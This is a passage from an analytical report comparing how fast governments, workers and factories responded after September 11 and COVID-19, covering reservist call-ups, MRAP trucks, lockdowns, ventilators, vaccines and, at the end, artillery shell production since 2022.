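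These totals poorly measure how many people were willing to serve, because the services recruited to fixed targets. *Recruiting Picture Murky in Post-Sept. 11 World* (Garamone, 2002) reported that the Pentagon planned to keep the active force at about 1.4 million. Calls to recruiters and visits to their websites had jumped, but many callers were veterans, older people or citizens who only wanted to express their pride. In December 1941, by contrast, the military had more volunteers than it could process and was about to grow several times over.

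Surveys measure willingness to serve more directly, and their results changed only slightly. CNA, a research institute, reports that 19 percent of young people surveyed before the attacks expected to serve in the military in the next few years, compared with 21 percent just after. The figure was back to 19 percent in November 2001, fell to 16 percent in December and reached 24 percent in January. The survey could not reliably detect differences of less than five points, so most of these changes could be noise.

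Some groups seem to have responded more strongly. Recruits' average scores on the military's aptitude test rose in the years after 2001, according to *As Teens Born After 9/11 Reach Military Age, Recruiters Face New Challenges* (2019), as one would expect if recruiters could be choosier. *The Long Run Effects of Military Service* identifies hundreds of counties where people aged 18 to 24 at the time of the attacks enlisted at nearly twice the rate of those slightly older. But the study looked for counties with large responses, so its result is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

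The government could get people faster from the reserves, whose members had already trained and agreed to serve if called. On September 14, 2001, Bush declared a national emergency, which allowed him to call up as many as a million reservists, and approved an initial call for up to 50,000, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *September 14, 2001*. About 60,000 were on duty by mid-December. By August 2003, the government had called up about 300,000 of the 1.2 million available reservists since the attacks, according to GAO's *DOD Actions Needed to Improve the Efficiency of Mobilizations for Reserve Forces* (2003).

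Even with these trained people, mobilization was slow. The military's plans covered wars against other countries, and none called for guarding airports or patrolling the skies over American cities, so officials improvised. The secretary of defense signed 246 deployment orders for about 280,000 reservists, whereas the 1991 Gulf War had taken fewer than ten orders for 220,000. About a quarter of the reserve was not readily available. More than 70,000 reservists had not finished their training, and the Army had wrong addresses for at least 40,000 former soldiers still subject to recall.

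Defense spending rose from about 3 percent of GDP in 2001 to just under 4 percent in 2004 and stayed below 5 percent throughout the wars that followed. During World War II, it had exceeded a third of GDP.

### Armored trucks for Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and its enemies there soon relied heavily on roadside bombs. The Army and Marines mostly drove Humvees, light vehicles with flat undersides that gave poor protection against blasts from below. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs), heavy trucks built to protect their crews from such blasts.

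The Marine Corps sent Humvees with extra armor instead. It ordered its first 144 MRAPs in November 2006, 21 months after the request, according to Sullivan, in *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (2009). In May 2007 Robert Gates, the new secretary of defense, made the trucks the Pentagon's most important purchase. Production then rose very quickly:

| Month in 2007 | MRAPs built or received | Planned |
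|---|---|---|
| February | 10 | |
| June | 82 | |
| October | 419 | 489 |
| November | 809 | 997 |
| December | 1,187 | 1,280 |

The June figure and the October plan come from a Pentagon briefing that July, reported in *MRAPs Settle In* (2007), and the December figures come from Inside Defense, a trade publication. Monthly output grew more than fourteenfold in six months, doubling about every seven weeks, but narrowly missed the targets. By July 2009 the companies had built 16,204 MRAPs.

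Top priority meant that suppliers had to fill MRAP orders before most others. The Army also lifted a restriction on where armor steel could come from, and the Pentagon paid to expand steel and tire production. In June 2007 the tire industry could make about 1,000 suitable tires a month, while the December target required 6,000. Several companies bought steel or built plants with their own money before they had orders.

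Sullivan explains that the Pentagon also asked for less than usual, accepting only proven technology and keeping its requirements to a minimum. It hired nine companies at once, two of which soon dropped out. It ordered thousands of trucks before testing was complete and installed the radios itself. The trucks handled badly off-road, some needed repairs after delivery, and the mixture of designs made maintenance harder, but they protected their crews much better, as intended.

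An internal study blamed the earlier delay for hundreds of Marine deaths and injuries, as Lardner reported in *Study faults vehicle choice* (2008). Marine officials replied that no company could have supplied so many vehicles quickly in 2005, and that armored Humvees were adequate against the bombs then in use. Production in 2007 casts doubt on the first claim, because companies using existing designs went from 10 trucks a month to more than a thousand a month in ten months. A similar push in 2005 might have gone more slowly, but it would very likely have delivered trucks sooner than waiting did.

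Of the five intervals, the one between recognition and decision accounted for most of the lost time. The burst of production is also less impressive as an example of industrial growth than it looks in the table. It started from almost nothing, and the whole program cost $22.7 billion over several years, less than 0.2 percent of one year's GDP. A country can raise output this fast when the product needs only a small share of its steel, tires and skilled workers.

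### How long people stayed united

In Gallup's polls, approval of President Bush jumped from 51 percent just before the attacks to 86 percent within days and 90 percent later that month. It was in the high 60s a year later and below 60 by the eve of the Iraq invasion, then briefly passed 70 once the fighting began. Trust in the federal government fell sooner. In October 2001, about 60 percent of Americans said they trusted it all or most of the time, the highest share in three decades, but only around 40 percent said so the following summer.

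Approval of a president is not quite the same as solidarity, and people may tell a pollster things they don't act on. The sociologist Randall Collins looked instead at visible behavior, especially the display of American flags, and followed how it changed over time. His 2004 study, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *Social Solidarity as an Effect of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks*, divides the response into four phases:

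1. For the first few days, people were in shock and reacted in their own ways.
2. Over the next week or two, they settled on standard symbols of solidarity.
3. Solidarity then stayed high for two to three months.
4. It declined gradually and was close to normal after six to nine months.

Collins also found that only a minority of people took part in displays of solidarity, although large majorities vaguely claimed they had. Participants clustered in local groups whose members encouraged one another. Anniversaries and ceremonies could briefly revive the feeling.

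The study covers one attack in one country, and flags are only a rough sign of what people will do. Someone who has taken down a flag may still be willing to accept a new tax or job. Even so, the study's timeline is informative when compared with the TSA's. Congress created the agency during the months of high solidarity, but the agency did nearly all of its hiring after those months, when it was relying on a legal deadline, a budget and people who wanted the jobs.

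### Missed warnings and wrong targets

The authorities had chances to act before the hijackings. At check-in, a computer system flagged eight of the 19 hijackers for extra attention, and an airline employee who found two others suspicious flagged them as well, according to the 9/11 Commission. This affected only their checked bags, which the airlines held until the men had boarded or, in one case, screened for explosives. Those precautions might have stopped a suitcase bomb, but they were useless against hijackers who carried knives on board.

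Intelligence agencies had warnings too. The president's daily briefing of August 6, 2001, was headlined "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." The CIA had known about two of the future hijackers since early 2000 but did not put them on the government's watch list until late August 2001. These clues look more obvious now than they did then, among many others, and none gave the date or the targets. In Friedman's terms, the government could have had a negative first lag, as it partly did before Pearl Harbor, but most of the response began after the planes had hit.

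Once people started to act quickly, they sometimes acted on false information. At 9:21 that morning the FAA told the military that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, though it had hit the North Tower 35 minutes earlier. Air defense officers sent fighters from Langley, Virginia, to intercept it. The fighters flew east over the ocean because of a confused flight plan and were about 150 miles away when the Pentagon was hit.

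The Iraq War was a far more damaging mistake. Senior officials discussed attacking Iraq within days of September 11. The administration later argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and might share them with terrorists, and Congress authorized an invasion in October 2002. Iraq had played no part in the attacks, and American inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons after the invasion. The war killed nearly 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqis. It also occupied a large share of the people mobilized after 2001. The Army alone had more than 100,000 reservists on duty from February 2003, as the invasion approached.

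The invasion of Iraq came 18 months after the attacks and followed a long public debate, so haste cannot fully explain the decision. Supporters of the war argued that September 11 had shown the danger of waiting for certainty, which made weak evidence easier to accept. Many Americans also misunderstood who had attacked them. In a Washington Post poll in August 2003, about seven in ten thought it likely that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had been personally involved in the attacks.

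## How quickly did governments, workers and factories respond to COVID-19?

COVID-19 had no single starting event from which to measure the response. On December 31, 2019, health officials in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million, reported 27 cases of pneumonia with an unknown cause. Most governments outside East Asia did little to restrict daily life until mid-March, about eleven weeks later. Most of that delay fell in the first of the five intervals, the one before recognition.

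- December 31, 2019: Wuhan reported the cases. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from the city the same day.
- January 11, 2020: A team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genome, which gave other scientists enough information to start designing tests and vaccines.
- January 20: China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. South Korea found its first case that day, and the United States announced its first a day later.
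- January 23: China locked down Wuhan.
- January 30: The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency.
- March 9: Italy announced a national lockdown.
- March 11: The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.
- March 13: President Trump declared a national emergency.
- March 16: The British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact. Six counties around San Francisco ordered residents to stay at home.
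- March 19: California gave the same order to the whole state.
- March 23: The United Kingdom went into lockdown.

### Early and late responders

Taiwan had lived through an outbreak of SARS, a related disease, in 2003. It opened a central command center on January 20, 2020, a day before it found its first COVID-19 case. It banned the export of masks on January 24 and began rationing them on February 6. Meanwhile, its factories raised output from about 2 million masks a day to about 10 million by mid-March. In 2020, Taiwan had seven COVID-19 deaths in a population of almost 24 million and never locked down.

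South Korea was slow to test for MERS, another coronavirus disease, during a 2015 outbreak that killed 38 people there. It then changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. On January 27, 2020, when South Korea had four known COVID-19 cases, officials asked more than 20 companies to develop a test. They approved the first one on February 4, and by early March laboratories had tested more than 100,000 people. Fewer than 1,000 South Koreans died of COVID-19 that year, compared with more than 340,000 Americans.

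Taiwan and South Korea differed from other countries in more than speed. Taiwan is an island, South Korea's only land border is closed, and both governments used phone records to trace people in ways that many Americans or Britons might have refused. But both had the same warning as everyone else and acted on it weeks earlier.

The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames Britain's delay on poor information as well as a lack of urgency. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the country had so little testing that ministers did not realize how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave them misleading assurances about preparedness. By March 13 it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated and that hospitals might not cope. The government issued advice three days later and ordered a lockdown a week after that.

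The inquiry concludes that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and cites modelling in which this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 1. That number depends on how people would have behaved in the extra week, and many were already reducing contact without an order. There is much less doubt that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths, because infections were growing so fast that a week made a large difference.

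### Countries moved together in March

Once governments recognized the danger, they acted within days. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, by Hale, Angrist and colleagues, reports that most of the 183 countries it compared moved to a high level of response within the same two weeks in mid-March. More than 400 volunteers recorded what governments did each day for the project.

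*A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) uses the project's stringency index, which scores closures and limits on movement from 0 to 100. At the start of March, 90 percent of countries scored between 0 and 25. By the end of the month, 90 percent scored between 45 and 95. Governments took similar steps in a similar order. They usually started with public information and travel controls, then added testing and closed schools, and issued stay-at-home orders late. In April, almost 70 percent of countries had a compulsory stay-at-home order or curfew somewhere in their territory.

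The index is a little crude. It gave Britain and France the same score for stay-at-home orders in the spring of 2020, although only France required residents to fill in a form to leave the house. It also records the strictest rule in force anywhere in a country, so it can make a local lockdown look national.

Local conditions do not easily explain the timing. In most countries the sharp rise in restrictions came before the tenth death, and in many it came before the tenth recorded case. Hale and colleagues suggest that governments were watching their neighbors and acting together. If so, this helped countries with few cases act early once alarm spread in March, but before then it had led countries such as Britain and the United States to wait while others waited.

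Governments' responses soon diverged. Phillips and colleagues found that the range of index scores for the middle half of countries widened from 17 points at the beginning of April to 30 by the middle of June.

### How much did the orders matter?

Many people had stopped going out before anyone ordered them to. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effect of legal orders in the United States from that of people's own decisions. They used location data from almost 45 million phones to count visits to more than 2.25 million businesses, including shops, restaurants and theaters, from March 1 to May 16.

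Goolsbee and Syverson compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. Comparing places before and after an order would be unreliable because a worsening outbreak both frightened customers and prompted officials to act, so most of the fall would be attributed to the order. In one commuting area, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the Mississippi in Iowa, never were.

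Visits fell by about 60 percent between the start of March and the week of April 12. The legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of this drop. Visits fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and people switched from busy shops to quieter ones in the same line of business. When states and counties lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5 percent.

The data exclude factories, and they count visits rather than purchases, so someone who shops half as often but buys twice as much each time would appear to have cut back. An order in Illinois may also have alarmed people in Iowa, and the method would count their response as voluntary. It would do the same for people who stayed home because of school closures or governors' warnings that applied on both sides of the border. "Voluntary" here means only that people were not under a stay-at-home order, and government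 may still have influenced them.

Goolsbee and Syverson discuss a rival estimate by Gupta and colleagues, who attributed 60 percent of the fall in employment to state policies but could not rule out that employment had begun to fall before the policies started. In the phone data, visits collapsed before most orders took effect, which supports Goolsbee and Syverson's smaller estimate, at least for customers. The orders had a bigger effect on where people went, shifting them from restaurants to grocery stores and from "nonessential" businesses to "essential" ones.

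### Who went home and who kept going to work

Office workers switched to remote work very quickly. In Gallup's polls, the share of employed Americans who said they had worked from home because of the virus rose from 31 percent in mid-March 2020 to 62 percent by early April. Surveys by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found that about 5 percent of paid working days were done at home before the pandemic and about 60 percent in May. The government's figure for May was only 35 percent, but it counted people working remotely because of the pandemic, not those who already did, and its sample included more low-paid workers.

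These workers already had computers and internet connections, and most kept the same job. The video service Zoom grew from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020, mainly by adding computing capacity. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do only about 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home.

Most of the others either lost their jobs or kept going in to work. American employers cut more than 20 million jobs in April alone. Some people quickly found new ones. Amazon announced on March 16 that it would hire 100,000 warehouse and delivery workers, and had done so four weeks later. The Transportation Security Administration had needed a year to hire about half as many airport screeners, but Amazon was adding people to an existing organization, for work that takes little training.

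Nurses, bus drivers, grocery clerks and farm workers mostly kept working, although early on nobody knew how dangerous the virus was and many lacked good masks. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the share of full-time workers missing work for health reasons in April 2020 was close to normal overall, but higher than expected in some exposed jobs, including personal care and factory production. Some operators of New York's power grid lived at their control centers for weeks.

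Some of these workers died as a result. In California, deaths among food and farm workers of working age were roughly 40 percent above the expected level from March to October 2020, according to a study led by Yea-Hung Chen. Attendance did fail where infection spread quickly. Outbreaks closed large meatpacking plants in April, and at the low point American beef and pork output was about 40 percent below the previous year's level, though it had mostly recovered by June.

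High attendance shows that people were willing to take a risk, but not why. Some felt a duty to patients or neighbors, and many could not afford to lose a paycheck. The virus was also much less dangerous to people of working age than to the old, which became clear within a few weeks.

### From need to large output

Four products show how long it took to go from an urgent need to large output.

| Product | Start | First output | Scale reached | Main obstacle |
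|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks in China | Late January 2020 | Factories already making them | 116 million a day by February 29 | Filter fabric |
| Ventilators from GM and Ford | Mid-March 2020 | Mid-April | 80,000 by the end of August | Parts in volume |
| US diagnostic tests | January 2020 | Early February, with a fault | Over 100,000 a day by the end of March, almost 2 million in December | A faulty kit and federal rules, then supplies |
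| US vaccines | January 2020 | Public vaccination from December 14 | 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021 | Proof that they worked, then factory capacity |

China made about half of the world's masks before the pandemic and could produce some 20 million a day. But the outbreak coincided with the Lunar New Year, when many workers had gone home, and on February 1 the factories made only about 10 million. Four weeks later they were making 116 million a day, according to China's National Development and Reform Commission. Part of this twelvefold rise came from workers returning from holiday, but output still reached nearly six times normal capacity.

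Masks are simple products, so companies that made cars or electronics could clear a floor and install the machines. The car maker BYD built its own machines and was producing 5 million masks a day by mid-March. The melt-blown fabric that filters the air was harder to produce because it requires specialized equipment, and its price rose more than tenfold. The state oil company Sinopec built a fabric plant in Beijing in 12 days, with a level of priority that few companies could expect elsewhere. Quality suffered in the rush, and in late March the Netherlands recalled 600,000 Chinese masks that did not fit or filter properly.

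### Ventilators

Ventilators are far more complicated, but American car makers delivered the first ones in a month. General Motors (2020) says its work with Ventec, a small ventilator company near Seattle, began with phone calls on March 17 and 18. GM contacted its suppliers on March 20 and within 72 hours had a plan to obtain every part. Workers began preparing an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on March 25. By mid-April, GM had delivered its first ten ventilators (ASME, *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*).

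GM's $489 million government contract called for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August, and GM delivered the last one on August 31. At that pace workers finished a ventilator about every seven minutes, whereas most ventilator plants had been making tens a week. Ford worked with General Electric on a simpler machine and had a contract to make 50,000 by July 13. It shipped the last on August 28, more than six weeks late, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ford Ends Ventilator Production After Making 50,000 for U.S.* (2020).

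Ventec already had a working design and engineers who knew it, so GM did not have to invent anything. GM contributed suppliers, a building and experience with mass production. It also avoided the repeated design changes that had slowed Ford's bomber plant in World War II.

Trump ordered GM to make ventilators on March 27, under a law that lets the government put its own orders first. His adviser Peter Navarro said the order was necessary because GM had "dragged its heels for days," Fortune (2020) reported, while GM and Ventec said the order changed nothing. The dates mostly support the companies, which had started looking for parts a week earlier. Still, a guaranteed buyer must have made it easier for them to keep spending.

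Most of the ventilators came too late for the first wave. New York's hospitals were fullest in April, when GM was making its first few machines. According to DispatchLIVE (2020), the government had 108,000 ventilators in its stockpile and 12,000 at hospitals by late August, partly because doctors had turned to less invasive ways of helping patients breathe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that within a week the government was canceling some of the remaining orders, after signing almost $3 billion in contracts. Overbuying was probably reasonable in March, when nobody knew how many people would need a ventilator, but a need can change in the five months it takes to fill an order.

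### Why the American tests were late

The United States designed a test within days of the genome's publication but still fell weeks behind. The CDC began sending kits for its own test to state and local laboratories in early February, and many of them soon found that one part of the kit could give false positives. The CDC later found contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. A 2023 government audit attributed the failure to weak internal controls at the CDC.

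The faulty kit would have mattered less if other laboratories had been free to use their own tests. Hospitals and universities often develop tests for their patients without asking federal regulators, but once the government declared an emergency, they needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a COVID-19 test. The rule was meant to keep bad tests off the market, but it left the country dependent on a single, faulty test.

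It took until February 26 for officials to tell laboratories that they could leave out the faulty part of the test, and until February 29 for the FDA to let qualified laboratories use their own tests before it had reviewed them. Until late February, the CDC also advised testing mainly people who had traveled to China or had contact with someone known to be infected, so doctors missed infections that people had caught in the United States. By the end of February, American laboratories had tested only a few thousand samples.

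Testing grew quickly after that, to more than 100,000 tests a day by the end of March and almost 2 million a day in December. Shortages of swabs, chemicals and staff then limited how fast it could grow. Most of the lost month had gone on waiting for a decision, and the laboratories, unlike the vaccine makers, did not have to find out whether their product would work at all.

### What made the vaccines quick

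A new vaccine normally takes 10 to 20 years to develop. In 2020, the first public COVID-19 vaccinations came eleven months after the virus's genome was published. The UK began on December 8 and the United States on December 14.

Much of the vaccine work was done before the pandemic. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the British inquiry, credits decades of research in her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*. That research included work on messenger RNA, a molecule that instructs cells to make a protein, which scientists had hoped to use in cancer vaccines. Scientists had also learned from earlier coronaviruses which protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape. Moderna, an American company, settled on its vaccine design two days after the virus's genome was published. Another part of the testing was also based on earlier work. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021),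 one company had more than ten earlier animal safety studies of the same basic technology and did not run a separate set for COVID-19.

Companies then overlapped the trials. A vaccine usually goes through a small safety trial, a medium-sized one and a large one that tests whether it prevents disease, with long reviews in between. One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing the second trial's data before starting the third, instead of the usual six months or so. Companies began their large trials before finishing the earliest ones, but all of them first collected initial safety and immune-response data from a small number of people.

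The companies also began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been thrown away, so the American government took on much of the financial risk. By the end of 2020, it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, spread over six candidates. Pfizer paid for its own trials, but it had an American order worth almost $2 billion before it knew whether its vaccine worked.

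The rapid spread of the virus also sped up the trials, because researchers can judge a vaccine only after enough volunteers have caught the disease. Pfizer's main result was based on 170 cases among about 44,000 volunteers, and 162 of those cases were in the placebo group.

Moving quickly had some drawbacks. One company did not have time to find the smallest dose that worked, so it chose a dose likely to be effective and accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary. Larger doses meant that factories, the next bottleneck, could supply fewer people, though a dose that was too low would have been worse.

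Vaccine production fell behind the original plan. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program, had aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By January 31, companies had released 63.7 million. GAO found shortages of plants that could put vaccine into sterile vials, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Trained workers were also scarce, so officials sped up visas for engineers who could install foreign equipment, and the military lent 16 quality-control staff to two plants. All American adults became eligible for a vaccine only in April 2021, fifteen months after scientists published the virus's genome.

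### How the response weakened

Support for the restrictions began to slip within weeks. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who said they were completely or mostly isolating themselves from people outside their household fell from 75 percent in early April 2020 to 58 percent by mid-May. Part of that drop was reasonable, since cases had fallen in the worst-hit places and people knew more about the risks.

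Compliance with other measures declined less. Petherick and colleagues, using surveys from 14 countries, found that people kept their distance somewhat less as 2020 went on but wore masks more. Goolsbee and Syverson repeated their study with later data and found that visits to businesses rose by about 8 percent where states lifted their orders that summer and fell by about 9 percent where states brought restrictions back in the autumn. This suggests that Americans responded to orders about as much as in the spring, even though the new ones were less strict.

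Governments became more reluctant to issue stay-at-home orders. Phillips and colleagues found that most countries with repeated orders waited for more cases each time. The Philippines imposed its first when it was recording 19 cases a day, its second at about 560 and its third at about 2,500. Some of this increase came from more testing, which detected a larger share of infections. Australia instead acted at lower counts each time, at about 330 cases a day, then 60, 19 and 5. It had nearly eliminated the virus and wanted to keep cases near zero.

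Agreement declined more clearly than compliance, at least in the United States. In March 2020, 79 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that public health officials such as those at the CDC were doing a good or excellent job. That share fell to 63 percent in August and 50 percent by January 2022. Republicans accounted for nearly all of the first drop. Their approval fell from 84 to 53 percent, while Democrats' barely changed. In Britain, the COVID-19 inquiry found that confusion between advice and law had damaged trust and compliance, and that reports of ministers and advisers breaking the rules had undermined confidence in government.

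Funding also declined. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief package of more than $2 trillion. Two years later Congress dropped a requested $15.6 billion in further COVID-19 funding from a spending bill, and the government stopped paying for uninsured people's testing and treatment. The health department took sole charge of the vaccine program at the start of 2022 without having worked out how to replace the specialists it was losing from the Defense Department, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). About 80 percent of Americans got at least one vaccine dose, but only about 17 percent got the updated booster offered from September 2022.

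### What the inquiries have concluded

Britain has held one of the most thorough inquiries into the response to COVID-19. In her report on political decisions, its chair, Heather Hallett, describes the response of the UK's four governments as repeatedly "too little, too late". She rejects the argument that the first lockdown was a mistake. In her view, the governments had no acceptable alternative by March 23, but only because they had wasted the time before it. They were slow again in the autumn, with the partial exception of Scotland.

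Hallett is much less critical of Britain's work on vaccines, and wants the country to keep its research networks and its willingness to fund several candidates at once. She strongly criticizes how it bought equipment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) reports that officials had no tested plan for buying quickly and that the supply chain relied too heavily on China. Of the roughly £15 billion spent on protective equipment, almost £10 billion was wasted. A special lane for priority offers tended to favor suppliers with connections to the government, which Hallett attributes to a lack of readiness rather than bad intentions. She had published five of her ten reports by July 2026, and a sixth, on social care, followed in October.

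The United States never set up an equivalent national commission. In December 2024, a House subcommittee with a Republican majority published a report that praised Operation Warp Speed and concluded that lockdowns had done more harm than good. Its Democratic members issued a separate report. The two countries' official accounts agree about the vaccines but disagree about whether the lockdowns were right.

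Australia had far fewer deaths per person than either country, but its government's inquiry reported in October 2024 that trust had eroded. It warned that Australians would probably not accept many of the same measures again.

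## What made some responses take days and others years?

In all three shocks, people stopped things much faster than they built things. The table lists the responses by the five intervals. Times in the last row start from the order or the urgent need, because factories often began retooling before their new workers arrived.

| Interval | Pearl Harbor | September 11 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to recognition | About a day | Less than an hour | Up to three weeks in Taiwan, about eleven in most countries outside East Asia |
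| Recognition to decision | Over three weeks to freeze car sales, almost 18 months to settle who was in charge | About 40 minutes to order every plane to land, ten weeks to create the TSA | Days to two weeks for most governments |
| Decision to stopping | Six or seven weeks to the last civilian car | A few hours to empty the sky | Six weeks for visits to businesses to fall 60 percent, mostly without orders |
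| Stopping to movement of workers | About a year for unemployment to halve | Three months for 60,000 reservists, a year for 55,600 screeners | Three weeks for office workers to go home, four for 100,000 Amazon hires |
| Movement of workers to large output | One year for tanks, two for synthetic rubber | Little needed at first; later, 13 months to reach 1,000 armored trucks a month | One month for Chinese masks, five for ventilators, 15 for vaccines |

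Response time depended largely on whether the steps could happen at the same time. On September 11, each of the 4,500 aircraft could land without waiting for most of the others. Many people can also be hired at once until everybody has to pass through one office, which is where the TSA's backlog of background checks formed. In a factory, delays tend to add up because each stage of retooling has to wait for the one before.

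For the armored trucks and the American COVID-19 tests, however, most of the delay came from waiting for a decision, not from production.

### Testing the possible causes

Across the cases, preparation was the factor most consistently linked to a fast response. South Korea, which had rewritten its approval rules after MERS, approved a COVID-19 test more than three weeks before American regulators let laboratories use their own. Trained reservists reported for duty within three months of September 11, while the TSA had to build a workforce almost from nothing. In 1942, some American arms came from factories the government had paid for before Pearl Harbor.

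But preparation is easy to overrate, because anyone looking back at a fast response will find some useful earlier preparation. Preparation also has to suit the event. The military's plans for calling up reservists did little to help guard airports, and British officials wrongly thought their country was ready for a pandemic. Idle capacity also costs money. The US Army buys most of its ammunition from five government-owned plants run by contractors, partly because private industry is unwilling to maintain so much capacity itself, according to GAO's *Army Ammunition* (2022).

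After Pearl Harbor, arms factories could recruit from the unemployed, but idle workers made much less difference in the other two cases. The TSA had about 30 applicants for every screener it hired and still needed a year to assess and check the applicants. Vaccine plants ran short of trained staff despite the mass layoffs of 2020. A large supply of unemployed people speeds up work that newcomers can learn in weeks. Unused factories have a similar limit, since a closed car factory has floor space and power but not the right tools.

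The authority to command firms mattered most when an activity had to stop. In 1942, only a government order could make rival car makers all stop production at the same time. The pandemic is a partial exception, because most people who stopped visiting shops did so without an order. Authority did less to speed up new production. The rubber program still took two years, and GM had begun its ventilator work before President Trump ordered it to.

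More complex products generally took longer, with masks the fastest, followed by ventilators and then bombers. But complexity does not explain the American shell program, described below. A basic artillery shell is a steel case filled with explosive, and armies have used such shells for well over a century.

Dependence on specialist suppliers better explains the pace of the shell program. In May 2024 an Army official told the trade publication Janes that explosives and propellants were slow to get into production (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). The European Union gave one Norwegian company, Chemring Nobel, €66.7 million to more than double its output of explosives (European Commission, 2025). In other cases the scarce input was filter fabric for masks, tires for armored trucks or machine tools for bombers. Each time, manufacturers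 of the final product depended on a much smaller industry that could not expand quickly.

These suppliers seldom expand unless they know somebody will keep buying. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defense commissioner, warned in late 2024 that European firms were unlikely to increase arms production without long-term contracts (*EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*, The Kyiv Independent). Even Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, has this problem. The head of the arms company Ukrainian Armor complained that the state had spent five months of 2026 on buying, which left six for production (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's shell factories outpace state orders, arms company chief says*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a plant with no other customers does stand idle between orders.

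Some makers of armored trucks showed in 2007 that firms don't always need a signed contract to start work. The Army later discovered in Texas that a contract does not guarantee any output.

Three shocks are too few to rank six possible causes statistically. The cases suggest that an order, or fear, is often enough to stop an activity quickly. Building something quickly depends far more on earlier preparation and on whether a few specialist suppliers can expand.

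### Growth before and after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière, who work with the research group Epoch AI, compared annual production multipliers before and after six sudden rises in demand. The final column below shows the multiplier after each rise divided by the multiplier before it.

| Product | Before the shock | After the shock | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, World War II | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
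| US tanks, World War II | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, World War II | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, World War II | About 1 | 4.65 | About 4.65 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 | About 1.7 |

Suppose an industry makes 1,000 fighters a year. At the old multiplier of 1.25, it would make 1,250 the next year and about 1,560 the year after. At 2.8, it would make 2,800 and then 7,840. Dividing 2.8 by 1.25 gives an acceleration of about 2.2, and the doubling time falls from about 37 months to 8. The acceleration compares the yearly multipliers. The growth rate itself rose about sevenfold, from 25 percent a year to 180 percent.

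Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks sped up production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. With a little rounding, that range covers both tank rows, the fighters and the shells. Rubber is far above it, and drones are below it.

Rubber is an exception because the industry started from almost nothing, so it could grow at a rate that an established industry could hardly match. American output rose about 91-fold between 1941 and 1944, or about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the figure in the table.

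The drone figure is harder to accept. A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft that its pilot steers through a live video feed, and armies use cheap ones to carry explosives. At a growth rate of 1.32-fold a year, going from one million drones to ten million would take more than eight years, but Ukraine has apparently done it in about two and a half. Denain and Rivière themselves describe production rising from small workshops to more than two million a year. The figure probably reflects a much larger total that includes civilian drones, in which case it is weak evidence of how fast the number of military drones grew.

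The result also depends on which date is used for the shock. American aircraft output was already growing almost as fast in 1941 as in 1942, so the acceleration in the fighter row seems to have started with the arms orders of 1940 rather than Pearl Harbor.

### Artillery shells since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the clearest recent test of how fast Western arms makers can expand. Ukrainian forces fired 6,000 to 8,000 shells a day that year, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026). The whole EU made 300,000 to 400,000 standard 155-millimeter shells a year, enough for five to ten weeks of firing at that rate.

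In March 2023, EU governments agreed to send Ukraine a million rounds within a year. They reached that total in November 2024, eight months late. Production still grew a great deal. In February 2026, Kubilius said Europe was making more than two million shells a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). Three months earlier, Polskie Radio's *Europe's 155mm shell output seen hitting 2 million in 2027* (2025) had relayed a Polish newspaper's estimate that production would not reach that level until 2027.

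The two may have been counting different things. Officials often quote capacity, which is what factories could make with enough orders and materials. In 2025, for example, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said Europe's annual capacity had grown sixfold in two years, according to Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold*. If Kubilius was describing actual output, it grew about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year after 2022.

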